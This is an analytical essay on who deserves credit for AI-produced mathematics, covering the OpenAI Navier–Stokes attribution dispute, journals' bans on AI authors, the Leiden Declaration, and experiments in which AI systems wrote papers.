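Buckmaster and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex, so OpenAI's systems had processed its competitors' work. Buckmaster says he asked on the calls whether the new model had been trained on their sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer.

He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, had not seen the proof, and was not accusing anyone. Some of the coverage was less careful. According to one headline on Ferreira's (2026) *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, a Tom's Hardware story, he said that OpenAI "scraped" his Codex session. According to another, he claimed that his work with Codex influenced the company's direction. He had only asked whether these things had happened.

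OpenAI has given a different answer for each way the pair's work could have reached its agents. It admits that a rumour about them started the effort. It denies that anyone, human or AI, saw their work before they published it, or accessed their data to solve the problem. At a press briefing Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models" (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Buckmaster's unanswered question, however, was about training, not prompting. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was unlikely, but that it "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

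The dates also don't show that the pair's drafts were in the training data, only that the drafts existed early enough to be included. The pair had their breakthrough on 15 August, OpenAI started training the new model on 28 August, and during the effort it switched its agents to a version that had been trained further.

OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result was unforced while the pair's was forced. Buckmaster was suspicious because of the similarities between the proofs. He called the word "forced" "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else working on that route and doubted that a model could arrive at it within days from the problem statement. Scientific American also reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

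A similar method is weak evidence of copying when both teams had the same source. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Statements C and D are in the official problem description, and OpenAI says it gave them to separate groups of agents from the start. An ordinary literature search could therefore account for what Buckmaster noticed. A detail in the proofs that otherwise appeared only in the pair's drafts would be much stronger evidence, and finding one would require closely comparing the two.

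OpenAI's assurance about de-identified data also fails to address a mathematician's risk of losing credit for an unpublished idea. Removing names from medical records protects patients by hiding whose records they are, but removing the name from an unpublished proof leaves the idea exposed. If a model did learn something from an anonymous draft, de-identification would have removed the name needed to credit its author.

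Axios asks whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Willison asks what companies mean when they say they will use customers' data to "improve model performance". He once asked someone at OpenAI whether a password-like key that Codex had read by accident could later appear in another user's session. The person assured him that the company took great pains to prevent this but would not explain how. He now asks whether a partial solution to a Millennium problem, worked out with ChatGPT, could help a later model solve the problem for somebody else first.

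Researchers will probably keep using the tools anyway. Suppose Maya keeps her work secret. If nobody beats her, her partial result is worth 0.3 and finishing the problem adds 1. Without a company's model, she has a 30% chance of finishing and a 20% risk of being beaten, so her expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.48. With the model, her chance of finishing doubles to 60%, and her expected payoff is (1 − r) × (0.3 + 0.6), where r is the new risk of being beaten. She does better with the model as long as r stays below about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a tool this useful can justify a large increase in risk, and Buckmaster's slow year followed by one extraordinary month suggests that the usefulness is real. So customers who dislike the terms may accept them, and companies will feel little pressure to improve them.

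TNW notes that the protection depends on terms that vary by product and plan. It also reports a post by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security machines without live web access. OpenAI may well be right that any influence was unlikely, but these assurances come from its own people, and customers have no way to check them.

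### Twenty-five Fields medallists and their critics

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration on 11 September, which one of them, Tao (2026), posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They do not mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without taking the time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They also argue that AI-conceived ideas will never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians develop them and pass them on.

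The complaint about citation only partly fits the Navier–Stokes case, since OpenAI's paper did cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The complaint about haste fits both teams better, although Buckmaster blamed outside pressure for his haste. Tao regretted that the medallists had also been too rushed to consult more widely.

Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reports that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier but now called it "that infamous advertisement". On 3 September, before either team had announced anything, Tao (2026) used Navier–Stokes as his example of a problem that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil for future research.

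More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but some prominent mathematicians refused. Gowers (2026) agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematics faces a crisis. He writes that some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He did not sign because he did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of others, but has never paid him.

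The replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) differ sharply. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI disrupts a system that rewards the first person to solve a difficult problem with prizes and prestige, and thinks mathematicians should get used to it. He observes that finding longitude at sea once attracted great effort and rich rewards, and that nobody mourns the skill now that satellites do the job. His employer also builds AI for mathematics, so he has as clear an interest in the question as OpenAI does.

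M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes the criticism most relevant to credit. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have always hired by counting papers. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks 25 Fields medallists wasted a chance to push institutions to change what they reward.

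The medallists ask companies, mathematicians and society to act, but Doğan is right that they do not say who should get credit for a theorem like OpenAI's, or propose rewarding anyone for explaining it. They could hardly have agreed on a rule in a week. Still, mathematicians have control over hiring committees that they do not have over OpenAI.

### What each rule would give

If all the credit goes to whoever finishes a result, OpenAI gets credit for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, Buckmaster and Alpöge get credit for forced Euler, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa get none for either. OpenAI's announcement comes close to dividing credit this way, but its paper does not. Fortnow's view that a company can be the author of work by a model nobody else can use also supports crediting OpenAI.

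Jaffe and Quinn's rule is little help here. They wanted to reserve credit for whoever proves what someone else has only announced, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved everything they claimed.

Assigning credit by what would have been lost without each party gives a strange result. OpenAI says its effort began because of a rumour that it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Without them there would have been no proof on 5 September, so the rule gives them a large share of the credit for a theorem they did not prove, because of gossip that was mostly wrong. The rule credits causes even when they are not contributions. Over a longer period, it also shrinks OpenAI's share. The pair already believed they could prove blowup for a weakened form of Navier–Stokes, and by November they had announced it for the unforced equations, which is the stronger theorem. OpenAI may have brought the forced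 result forward by only a few months, but this is hard to judge because by November the pair could also have learned from OpenAI's proof.

The Shapley value, which averages what each party adds across every order in which the parties could join, depends on facts outsiders don't have. Suppose OpenAI's theorem is worth 100, and any combination of parties is worth its percentage chance of proving it within a year. The chances below are invented.

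| If this is true | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needed the published method, and the pair's work played no part | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The model had a 60% chance without the published method | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| The model needed the published method, and the pair had a 50% chance of using it to finish without OpenAI | 58 | 8 | 33 |
| The pair's drafts also reached the model through training, and it could not have succeeded without them | 33 | 33 | 33 |

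The theorem is the same in every row. Compared with the first row, the pair's chance of finishing in the third row raises the originators' share by as much as the pair's own, because a second capable finisher makes OpenAI easier to replace, while both finishers still need the method.

Other mathematicians have begun assigning credit without waiting for a rule. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, start from what they call "the compact forced blowup solution of OpenAI" and show that a force which causes blowup exists near every smooth solution. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) cites OpenAI's 166-page manuscript, Buckmaster's manuscripts and Martínez-Zoroa's work. So far the theorem seems to be credited to OpenAI and the method to the two mathematicians in Spain. Mathematicians have also kept working in the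 area, though Jaffe and Quinn might have feared they would leave it. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) had appeared by November, and it also shows that the force can be made as small as one likes.

These papers are about the mathematics and do not settle the facts disputed in September. The agents' logs would show whether the agents had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers before they found the proof, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table. TNW wants to know which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on data from them, which affects the last row. It also matters what information reached OpenAI before 1 September. A rumour that somebody had solved two famous problems suggested to its researchers only that the problems might be within reach, but a tip that two particular people were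 succeeding with a forced equation would also have suggested which approach to try. Buckmaster says Alpöge had heard that information about their progress had reached OpenAI, but he does not say what it contained.

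## Why journals do not accept AI systems as authors

OpenAI put its own name on the Navier–Stokes paper. If it had named its model instead, hardly any journal could have accepted the paper, because almost every large publisher does not allow AI systems to be listed as authors. Most say that an author has to answer for the work and an AI system cannot. This is a good reason, but it proves less than journals usually think.

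### From Shalosh B. Ekhad to ChatGPT

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a co-author since the late 1980s. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1 he was using. In 1990 a combinatorics journal published a very short proof of Dixon's theorem, a classical identity, with Ekhad as the sole author. The practice remained one man's eccentricity, and it did little harm because everybody knew whose computer it was and a reader could check the proof with routine algebra.

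ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within weeks a few researchers had put it in their bylines. An editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice* listed it as an author until the journal removed its name. In January 2023 Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and thousands of other journals, announced that software could not be an author. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told The Verge that the company had felt compelled to clarify its position. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, followed on 13 February, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, followed in April.

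The *Science* journals were stricter. An early version of their rules, which two of their editors reproduce in slides (Vinson and Kmec, *AI in Publishing*), barred AI programs as authors and barred AI-generated text unless the editors gave permission. *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reports that in November 2023 the journals began allowing AI-generated text if authors declared it, but kept the ban on AI authors.

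*Science* changed its policy on AI-written text within ten months, but the rule on authorship has not changed in almost four years. In that time, AI models have gone from helping with nursing editorials to solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, reports that none of the 49 journal policies it examined allows an AI author.

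### The rules in force

Medical journals have the most detailed test. ICMJE, the committee of medical editors, asks every author to meet four criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. They drafted the paper, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They gave final approval to the published version.
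4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Anyone who meets only some of these criteria is acknowledged rather than listed as an author. Raising the money, supervising the group in a general way or proofreading the manuscript is not enough for authorship. An AI system might well meet the first two criteria. It could also type "I approve" and "I agree", but those words would not bind anyone. ICMJE explains that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work".

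ICMJE (2026) revised its recommendations in January and added a section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, that tells authors not to list or cite an AI system as an author.

COPE (2023) adds some legal reasons. AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Copyright and licensing are a real obstacle, since somebody has to sign the publishing contract. Conflicts of interest are less of an obstacle. A model may well have one, for instance when it writes about its maker's products, but the person using it can declare it. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*), so the rule also applies to mathematics.

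ACM (2023) requires an author to be an identifiable human being, to have made substantial intellectual contributions, and to take full responsibility for everything in the paper. It accepts pen names if it knows who is behind them, but it refuses anonymous authors and, for now, collective ones. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, points out in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, that these rules exclude "OpenAI" as an author just as they exclude ChatGPT. To publish its results in theoretical computer science in an ACM journal, OpenAI would have to name individual people as authors.

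ACM has since rewritten its rules on the use of AI. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the new text. Named authors are accountable for any problematic content "regardless of the source", and ACM may reject or retract the whole paper.

Springer Nature now sorts uses of AI by risk into green, amber and red. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) places "assigning authorship or accountability to AI systems" in the red class, along with fabricating data and leaving peer review to a chatbot. Its first principle is that "human accountability is non-transferable". This is firmer than an older Springer page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which held that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria" and so left open that a better model might. The new principle would apply however good the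 models became, because it concerns people.

The *Science* journals also bar papers from citing sources that an AI tool wrote or co-wrote, according to Manusights, which checked the policy in October 2026. Read strictly, this rule might stop a *Science* author from citing Ekhad's proof of Dixon's theorem, if an algebra program counts as AI.

All these publishers let researchers use AI extensively if they follow the journal's disclosure rules, which vary considerably.

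### What it means to answer for a paper

The reasoning behind the ban is short:

1. Every author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system cannot answer for the work.
3. So an AI system cannot be an author.

The second premise is easier to defend, although "answering" covers several jobs. If a reader writes in with a doubt about a paper, its author may have to explain the argument, look for a mistake, correct or withdraw the paper, and accept the consequences if the mistake was careless or dishonest.

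Current AI systems are good at the first two jobs. A reader stuck on page 40 of a proof may get a more patient explanation from a chatbot than from a busy professor. However, the company may have retired the model that wrote the paper, and a new session has no access to the old one unless somebody kept the records. People forget their old proofs too, and better record-keeping would fix much of this problem. An AI agent could also monitor an inbox and draft corrections.

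The last job is different because it depends on the threat of punishment. ACM can ban people from publishing, and a university can dismiss them. These threats matter because readers cannot check everything themselves. They trust that a team measured 400 patients partly because its members would lose a great deal if they had made the numbers up. Nobody knows how to put an AI system in that position. A commenter on Harris's newsletter post wrote that accountability is only meaningful if it can make a difference to whoever bears it. A company could suffer consequences on its model's behalf, but then the company would be the one held accountable.

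The threat matters less for a machine-checked theorem, because a proof that Lean has accepted does not depend on anyone's honesty. Someone still has to answer for the formal statement and the citations, so the second premise holds everywhere, but it matters much more for a drug trial than for a proof like Ekhad's.

### Dead authors, large collaborations and a cat

The first premise, that every author must be able to answer for the work, is harder to defend because journals have never applied it consistently.

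In 2015 Steve Butler and Ron Graham published a mathematics paper on Egyptian fractions with Paul Erdős, who had died in 1996, as their co-author. He could not have approved the final version or answered questions about it, so ICMJE's third and fourth criteria, taken literally, would exclude him. ACM explicitly allows authors who die or become incapacitated before publication to stay in the byline if they otherwise qualify and their estate or next of kin agrees.

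Unlike any AI system, dead authors were accountable while they were doing the work. A defender of the premise can point to that difference, but it doesn't explain why their names stay on papers. Nothing anybody does about an error in the 2015 paper can affect Erdős, and his co-authors can answer for all of it. They listed him because he did some of the mathematics, and leaving him out would have misled readers about where it came from.

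ACM lists deceased researchers as authors if they contributed enough, even though they cannot answer for the work. But if living researchers contribute enough to count as authors while serving a publication ban, ACM moves them to the acknowledgements, because they are not allowed to answer for it. ACM has reasons for both rules, but they are inconsistent about whether a byline should credit everyone who did the work or only those who can take responsibility for it.

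Very large collaborations also challenge the premise. In 2015 the teams running the two main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle. The paper had 5,154 authors, none of whom could vouch for everything in it.

Physicists have dealt with this by making their own rules. *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, another post on Harris's newsletter, draws on the historian Peter Galison's account of several of them. In 1988, years before it measured anything, the SLD collaboration, which built a detector at Stanford, decided that every physicist in the group would be an author of every physics paper, and that the engineers would be authors of the first paper only. In 1994 the DØ experiment near Chicago required an author to contribute twelve hours a week to a range of tasks. Under that rule, someone could become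 an author by maintaining equipment, without working on the analysis.

ICMJE's fourth criterion suits large collaborations better than ACM's third. A physicist can honestly promise to make sure that somebody looks into a problem, even if it is in a part of the detector she has never seen. ICMJE also expects authors to know which colleagues are responsible for which parts, and to have confidence in their integrity. No member of a group of five thousand could keep the promise ACM requires, to take "full responsibility for all content." ACM partly acknowledges this elsewhere in its 2023 policy, where it notes that it will not necessarily hold all authors equally accountable.

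The argument therefore needs a weaker premise, that each author must answer for part of the work and that together the authors must answer for all of it. An AI system still does not qualify, because it answers for none of the work. This version of the argument holds for large collaborations, but it is harder to apply to authors who have died, since they cannot answer for their work either.

Journals exclude AI systems as authors mainly because they cannot be held accountable for a paper, but accountability does not fully explain why a byline can be wrong. In 1975 the physicist Jack Hetherington had written a paper alone but used "we" throughout, and a colleague warned him that the journal would object. Rather than retype it, he added his Siamese cat as a co-author, under the name F. D. C. Willard, and *Physical Review Letters* published the paper. Hetherington could still answer for every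 line, but the byline was wrong because the cat had done no physics. That objection does not apply to an AI system that finds the key step of a proof, since it has contributed to the mathematics.

### Letting a person answer for the machine's part

ACM already holds every author responsible for the whole paper, including anything an AI system contributed. Listing the AI as a co-author and having a human author answer for its share, as another reader of *Quick clarification on authorship* proposed, would therefore not change the human's responsibility.

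Suppose Maya, the invented mathematician, publishes a paper in which an AI system supplied Lemma 4, and two years later a reader finds that the lemma is false. Under both the current rules and the compromise, the journal writes to Maya, who must fix the paper or retract it. The compromise therefore preserves accountability. If accountability were the only reason for the ban, journals would have no objection to this kind of byline.

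Journals also have other reasons. If an AI were listed as an author, Maya could blame it for mistakes, and Springer Nature's insistence that accountability cannot be transferred seems designed to prevent that. Databases also use bylines, and ICMJE notes that MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, lists as authors whichever names appear there. A popular chatbot could become the most published author in history within months, which would make author counts harder to use and give its maker a free advertisement at the top of every paper that listed it. Maya can instead use another part of the paper to report what the AI did, where she has more room to explain it.

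On balance, journals are right to refuse the compromise. The best argument for it is that people read bylines and skip the rest, so a hiring committee that sees Maya's name alone will tend to assume that Lemma 4 is hers, whatever is in the methods section. Journals could make this mistake less likely by printing a short statement of contributions next to the byline, which would cause fewer problems than giving a product an author's place. They refuse the compromise because they want the byline to list only people they can hold to account. That is a choice about what bylines should be for, and it does not follow from anything about AI.

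A more serious weakness of the current rules is that anyone can accept responsibility. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a post by one of the general co-chairs of an ACM conference on recommender systems, defends ACM's approach by arguing that an author can no more blame a language model than blame Excel. The writer takes full responsibility for the post while saying that an AI wrote most of it in about an hour. That is adequate for a blog post. But the post concedes that when an automated system runs a whole study, the authors may know the inputs and outputs without knowing every decision made along the way.

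If a reader asks why an AI system discarded 30 patients from the analysis, the paper's human authors can apologise and retract it, but they may not be able to explain the decision. Journals' authorship rules guarantee that there is a person to blame, but not that this person understands the work.

Some mathematicians want a stronger guarantee than an author's ability to answer questions. Hans-Christoph Grunau, a professor in Magdeburg, commented when he signed the Leiden Declaration that he wants human authors to take full responsibility for having developed the proofs and for having checked that they are correct and complete (Leiden Declaration's *Signatories*). Nobody could meet that standard for a proof that an AI system had developed alone.

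### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a September 2025 conference on mechanisation and mathematical research at Leiden University's Lorentz Center. About 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians. Sixteen people then spent eight months drafting the declaration and collecting comments on it, and published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's worldwide body, endorsed it. More than 3,300 people had signed by the end of July, and the number later passed 4,400.

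Its recommendations cover many topics besides authorship, including open science, peer review, military uses of mathematics and the regulation of AI companies. The clause headed "Affirm the humanity of authorship" was the controversial one. It states that credit and responsibility belong to humans in the mathematical community, not to automated systems, and that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

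The Declaration goes further than COPE or ICMJE, which mainly argue that AI systems cannot take responsibility for a paper. It also reserves credit for humans, so it would still exclude an AI system that could be held accountable.

Timothy Gowers attended the conference but did not sign the Leiden Declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he explains that his main doubt is about the clause affirming the humanity of authorship. His example is the unit-distance problem, an Erdős question that an OpenAI model answered in May. People explained the proof very well, and the model relied on some difficult mathematics that people had produced. But nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and Gowers thinks nobody should. He asks what affirming the humanity of authorship would mean in such a case.

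He also imagines a future in which AI systems read the literature, solve whatever problems they find and check the solutions in Lean. Humans would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for, and he wonders whether mathematicians should call such results undesirable for that reason. Perhaps theorems would no longer belong to anyone, much as most stars have no name and none is named after the astronomer who found it. He isn't in a hurry for this to happen, but thinks people might be content once it had.

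Tom Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, gave Harris the same reason for not signing.

The clause is compatible with the unit-distance example if it only forbids crediting the machine. Mathematicians could then credit the explainers for their explanations, the earlier authors for their theorems, and no one for finding the proof. But this fits poorly with the Declaration's own list of the values of mathematics, under which every result has particular authors who get the credit and answer for any mistakes. The unit-distance proof has no such author. The Declaration instead points to the collective labour of everyone whose mathematics the model drew on. That fairly describes where the proof came from, but it doesn't identify an author, because thousands of people, many of them dead and most of them unaware of the result, can't take responsibility for it.

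### Harris's defence of the clause

Harris, one of the sixteen people who wrote the Declaration, defends the clause in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* without claiming that logic requires authors to be human. He follows the philosopher Michel Foucault's essay "What is an Author?" in regarding authorship as a fairly recent social convention. For him, choosing who counts as an author is therefore a political decision, in the old sense of deciding how a community should live together. Journals currently admit only human authors, and he wants to keep it that way. Gowers and Hales disagree, and he expects the community to settle the matter as it settles other political questions.

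The authorship rules of the physics collaborations support his view. Nobody could have deduced from the meaning of the word "author" that twelve hours a week was the right threshold for DØ, or that engineers should be listed on the first SLD paper and no others. Physicists agreed on these rules, and because other physicists knew them, the long bylines misled nobody in the field. If mathematicians agree that a byline lists the people who vouch for a paper, then putting a human's name on a machine's proof is no more false than putting a technician's name on an analysis she never saw.

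A community can choose what a byline means, but that doesn't change who found a proof. In the unit-distance case, a model found it. The clause mixes a rule about whom to credit with a description of how results come about. Harris defends the rule, while Gowers objects mostly to the description. Mathematicians could keep the rule and still state plainly, near the top of the paper, that no human found the argument.

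Harris also offers two arguments for excluding machines. The first is that an author must intend to be one. If a huge pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. That is surely right, but AI agents that read papers, try approaches and drop the ones that fail, as OpenAI's did for 88 hours, are not much like falling blocks. Harris would ask whether such a system intends to be a mathematician rather than a ballet dancer, and it probably doesn't. But intending to be an author is a demanding test for people too. Mathematicians sometimes publish results from a dead colleague's notebooks under his name, without knowing whether he meant anyone to see them.

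His second argument is about responsibility. In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide tank at Bhopal in India and killed thousands of people. Courts spent decades deciding who should pay, and nobody proposed putting the tank on trial. This is a vivid defence of the second premise of the accountability argument, but it is a weaker reason to deny credit, because nobody thinks the tank achieved anything. Harris makes a better comparison in the discussion under his post (Silicon Reckoner). He says he did not pay his fare to the train that took him to Philadelphia, although the train did most of the work.

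Readers challenged Harris's argument that authorship is a political matter. One pointed out that some words extend to new cases without anyone having to decide that they do, as "fall over" does to robots. Perhaps "author" applies just as straightforwardly to an AI system that independently proves a theorem and writes it up. The same reader thought Harris contradicted himself by calling authorship political and then giving reasons why machines lack the qualities it requires. Harris denied this, and he seems right, since people give reasons for political choices all the time. Another reader observed that Foucault ends his essay by imagining a culture that doesn't need authors, which is closer to Gowers's nameless stars than to the Leiden clause.

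Whether "author" applies to an AI system seems harder to decide than whether "fall" applies to a robot. Falling is only a physical event, whereas a byline carries a reward and an obligation, and a community can reasonably reserve bylines for those who can use the reward and meet the obligation. Harris's case is therefore strongest where it is political. This also means that mathematicians could decide differently later without having made a mistake now.

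### Continuity and creditworthiness

Days after *Nature* announced its ban, the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University questioned the ban's justification and breadth in *AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023). The paper proposes two other considerations for deciding when researchers must credit an AI writer. Continuity is how substantially the AI's contributions carry through to the finished work. Creditworthiness is whether that kind of product would normally earn a human author academic or professional credit.

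Both are easy to apply to simple cases.

| What the AI system did | Continuity | Creditworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar throughout | High | Low |
| Proposed a hypothesis that the authors later dropped | None | Possibly high |
| Drafted the review of earlier literature | High | Moderate |
| Found the decisive lemma, which the paper uses | High | High |

The first two cases need no credit, and the last clearly does. In the third, the tests and ICMJE's criteria give different results. A doctoral student who drafted a long literature review would often expect to be a co-author, but ICMJE holds that writing assistance alone does not qualify anyone for authorship.

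Continuity is harder to judge when researchers keep an idea but change the wording. In Ravi Vakil's project on spheres, someone comparing drafts might find little of the AI's proof of the simple case in the general argument, even though the general argument kept the structure that proof revealed. The test has to follow ideas through a project, which requires someone to have kept a record of them.

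The advantage of these tests is that they concern what the AI system did, which critics of the Leiden clause believe the clause misdescribes. Under them, the unit-distance model would have received credit without any argument about intentions or Bhopal. They also apply the same standard to people and machines, which ICMJE's fourth criterion cannot do.

Neither test establishes who will answer for the paper. A system could score perfectly on both, and readers would still have nobody to write to. The tests therefore cannot replace the accountability rule, but journals could use them to decide what a paper must report about the AI's part, and keep ICMJE's criteria for deciding who is listed as an author. Creditworthiness in particular would help an editor recognize when a vague line of thanks to a chatbot is not enough.

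### Inventors, copyright and the missing human

Patent and copyright law now have much the same rule, mostly because of cases brought by Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The US appeals court for patent cases ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023. South Africa did grant him a patent, but its patent office doesn't examine applications in any depth. Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, with another of his systems as its author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, partly because American copyright law assumes that authors can own property, sign documents, die and leave heirs. Later that year, Italy added a human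 authorship requirement to its Copyright Act, which the law firm McDermott compares with the Leiden clause.

These rulings are based on the wording of statutes, and the judges did not consider whether a machine can answer for an invention. Inventors don't have to vouch for their inventions as authors vouch for papers. Patents exist mainly to give people an incentive to invent and to publish their inventions, and machines don't need that incentive. This rationale is closer to the view of credit as a reward than to anything in COPE's statement.

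Patent law excludes AI systems as inventors and then requires that a human did enough to be the inventor. The second step is more useful to journals. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to use a test designed for joint inventors, which required each named person to have contributed significantly to the invention. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The office now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and asks only whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their own mind. Someone who only asks an AI system for a better food container and receives a finished design will struggle to meet that test. If nobody meets it, the design cannot be patented and anyone may make the container.

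Journals' rules also raise the question of whether any human qualifies as an author, though journals seldom ask it. ICMJE's first criterion requires each author to have contributed substantially, and ACM's second is similar. When an AI system did nearly everything, a person who only typed in the problem and checked the formatting meets neither criterion, even if they are willing to take responsibility. A container that can't be patented can still be sold, but a journal that applied either set of criteria to the letter could not publish a proof with no qualified author under any name.

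## Who signs work produced mainly by AI

Even if no human is qualified to sign a proof, it can appear on a website or in a company's code repository, and whoever releases it has to decide whose name to put on it. Since 2025, people have credited such proofs to a human, an invented scholar, a company with no named staff, or the AI model alone.

Deciding who signs was easier when people built a machine for one job. Ross King recalls in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* how his robot Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to tell them apart, and revised its hypotheses. King and his colleagues reported Adam's discoveries in 2009 under their own names. That seems fair, because they had designed the robot and supplied its knowledge of biology. Today's systems are general-purpose, and the person who starts one may contribute little else.

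### Three experiments from 2025

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a system called the AI Scientist to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished manuscript. In early 2025 its researchers gave the system a broad topic and let it propose hypotheses, write and run code, and draft papers. They picked three manuscripts and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers had agreed to the experiment. The reviewers, who knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, accepted one of the three.

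Sakana then withdrew the paper before publication, as it had arranged with the organisers, according to *It Was Never About How Capable AI Is. It’s About Who’s Accountable*, an article from Enago, a company that sells services to authors. So nobody had to answer for the paper's mistakes. Sakana's staff found, for example, that it credited a famous type of neural network from 1997 to a source from 2016. The people who built the AI Scientist did sign a paper about the system, which *Nature* published in March 2026.

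Enago also describes an independent evaluation of an earlier version. About 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors, some manuscripts contained invented numbers, and the system's own reviewing component recommended rejecting all seven papers the system had produced. Enago concludes that a system that cannot reliably judge its own work is not an author. That argument is weak, since human authors often misjudge their own papers and later systems may not have this weakness. Enago's question about whom to call when something in a paper goes wrong is a better argument.

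Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou of Stanford and his colleagues ran in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system as the first author of every paper. People could be co-authors as advisers or supervisors, and a checklist recorded how much the AI and the people had done at every stage, from hypothesis to writing. AI models reviewed the submissions first, and human experts then assessed the strongest. The organisers received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

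In one accepted paper, the Berkeley economist Min Min Fong and her colleagues used AI to study San Francisco's policy of waiving towing fees for low-income people. The AI sped up the calculations but kept giving the wrong start date for the policy, an error the human researchers had to catch. The AI was still listed as first author. The conference shows that many researchers will list an AI system first when a venue asks them to, though people who dislike the idea presumably stayed away.

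In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) describe inventing a scholar named Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and setting up a Google Scholar profile for her. An automated script, and later an agent running on Claude 4.5, wrote more than ten papers on AI and academic publishing under her name. The three researchers designed the system and steered it away from medicine and the natural sciences, where a false claim could do harm. Because journals and preprint servers do not accept AI authors, the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar found them.

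Every paper included a statement that Rachel So is an "AI scientist", but people who saw only her name or profile could easily miss it. In August 2025 the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited her to review a manuscript, and ten days later a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university cited her. The team declined the invitation without telling the editor that she was an AI, to avoid disturbing the experiment. They think the student probably didn't know either. One citation and one invitation are weak evidence that the academic world accepts AI scholars, but better evidence that editors and students rely on names and profiles without checking who is behind them.

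The statement in Rachel So's papers does not name anyone who takes responsibility for them. Monperrus and colleagues signed their report on the project as its three authors, each with a footnote that begins with the word "Human". They acknowledge that Claude 4.5 drafted parts of the report and take full responsibility for it. They argue for accepting AI authorship, but a preprint server would not have let them list Claude as an author.

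### OpenAI's ten results

These experiments produced minor papers that few people needed to rely on, but the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 mattered to specialists in several fields. OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the correctness of the results and credited the Astra model with the mathematics. The manuscript names no individual author.

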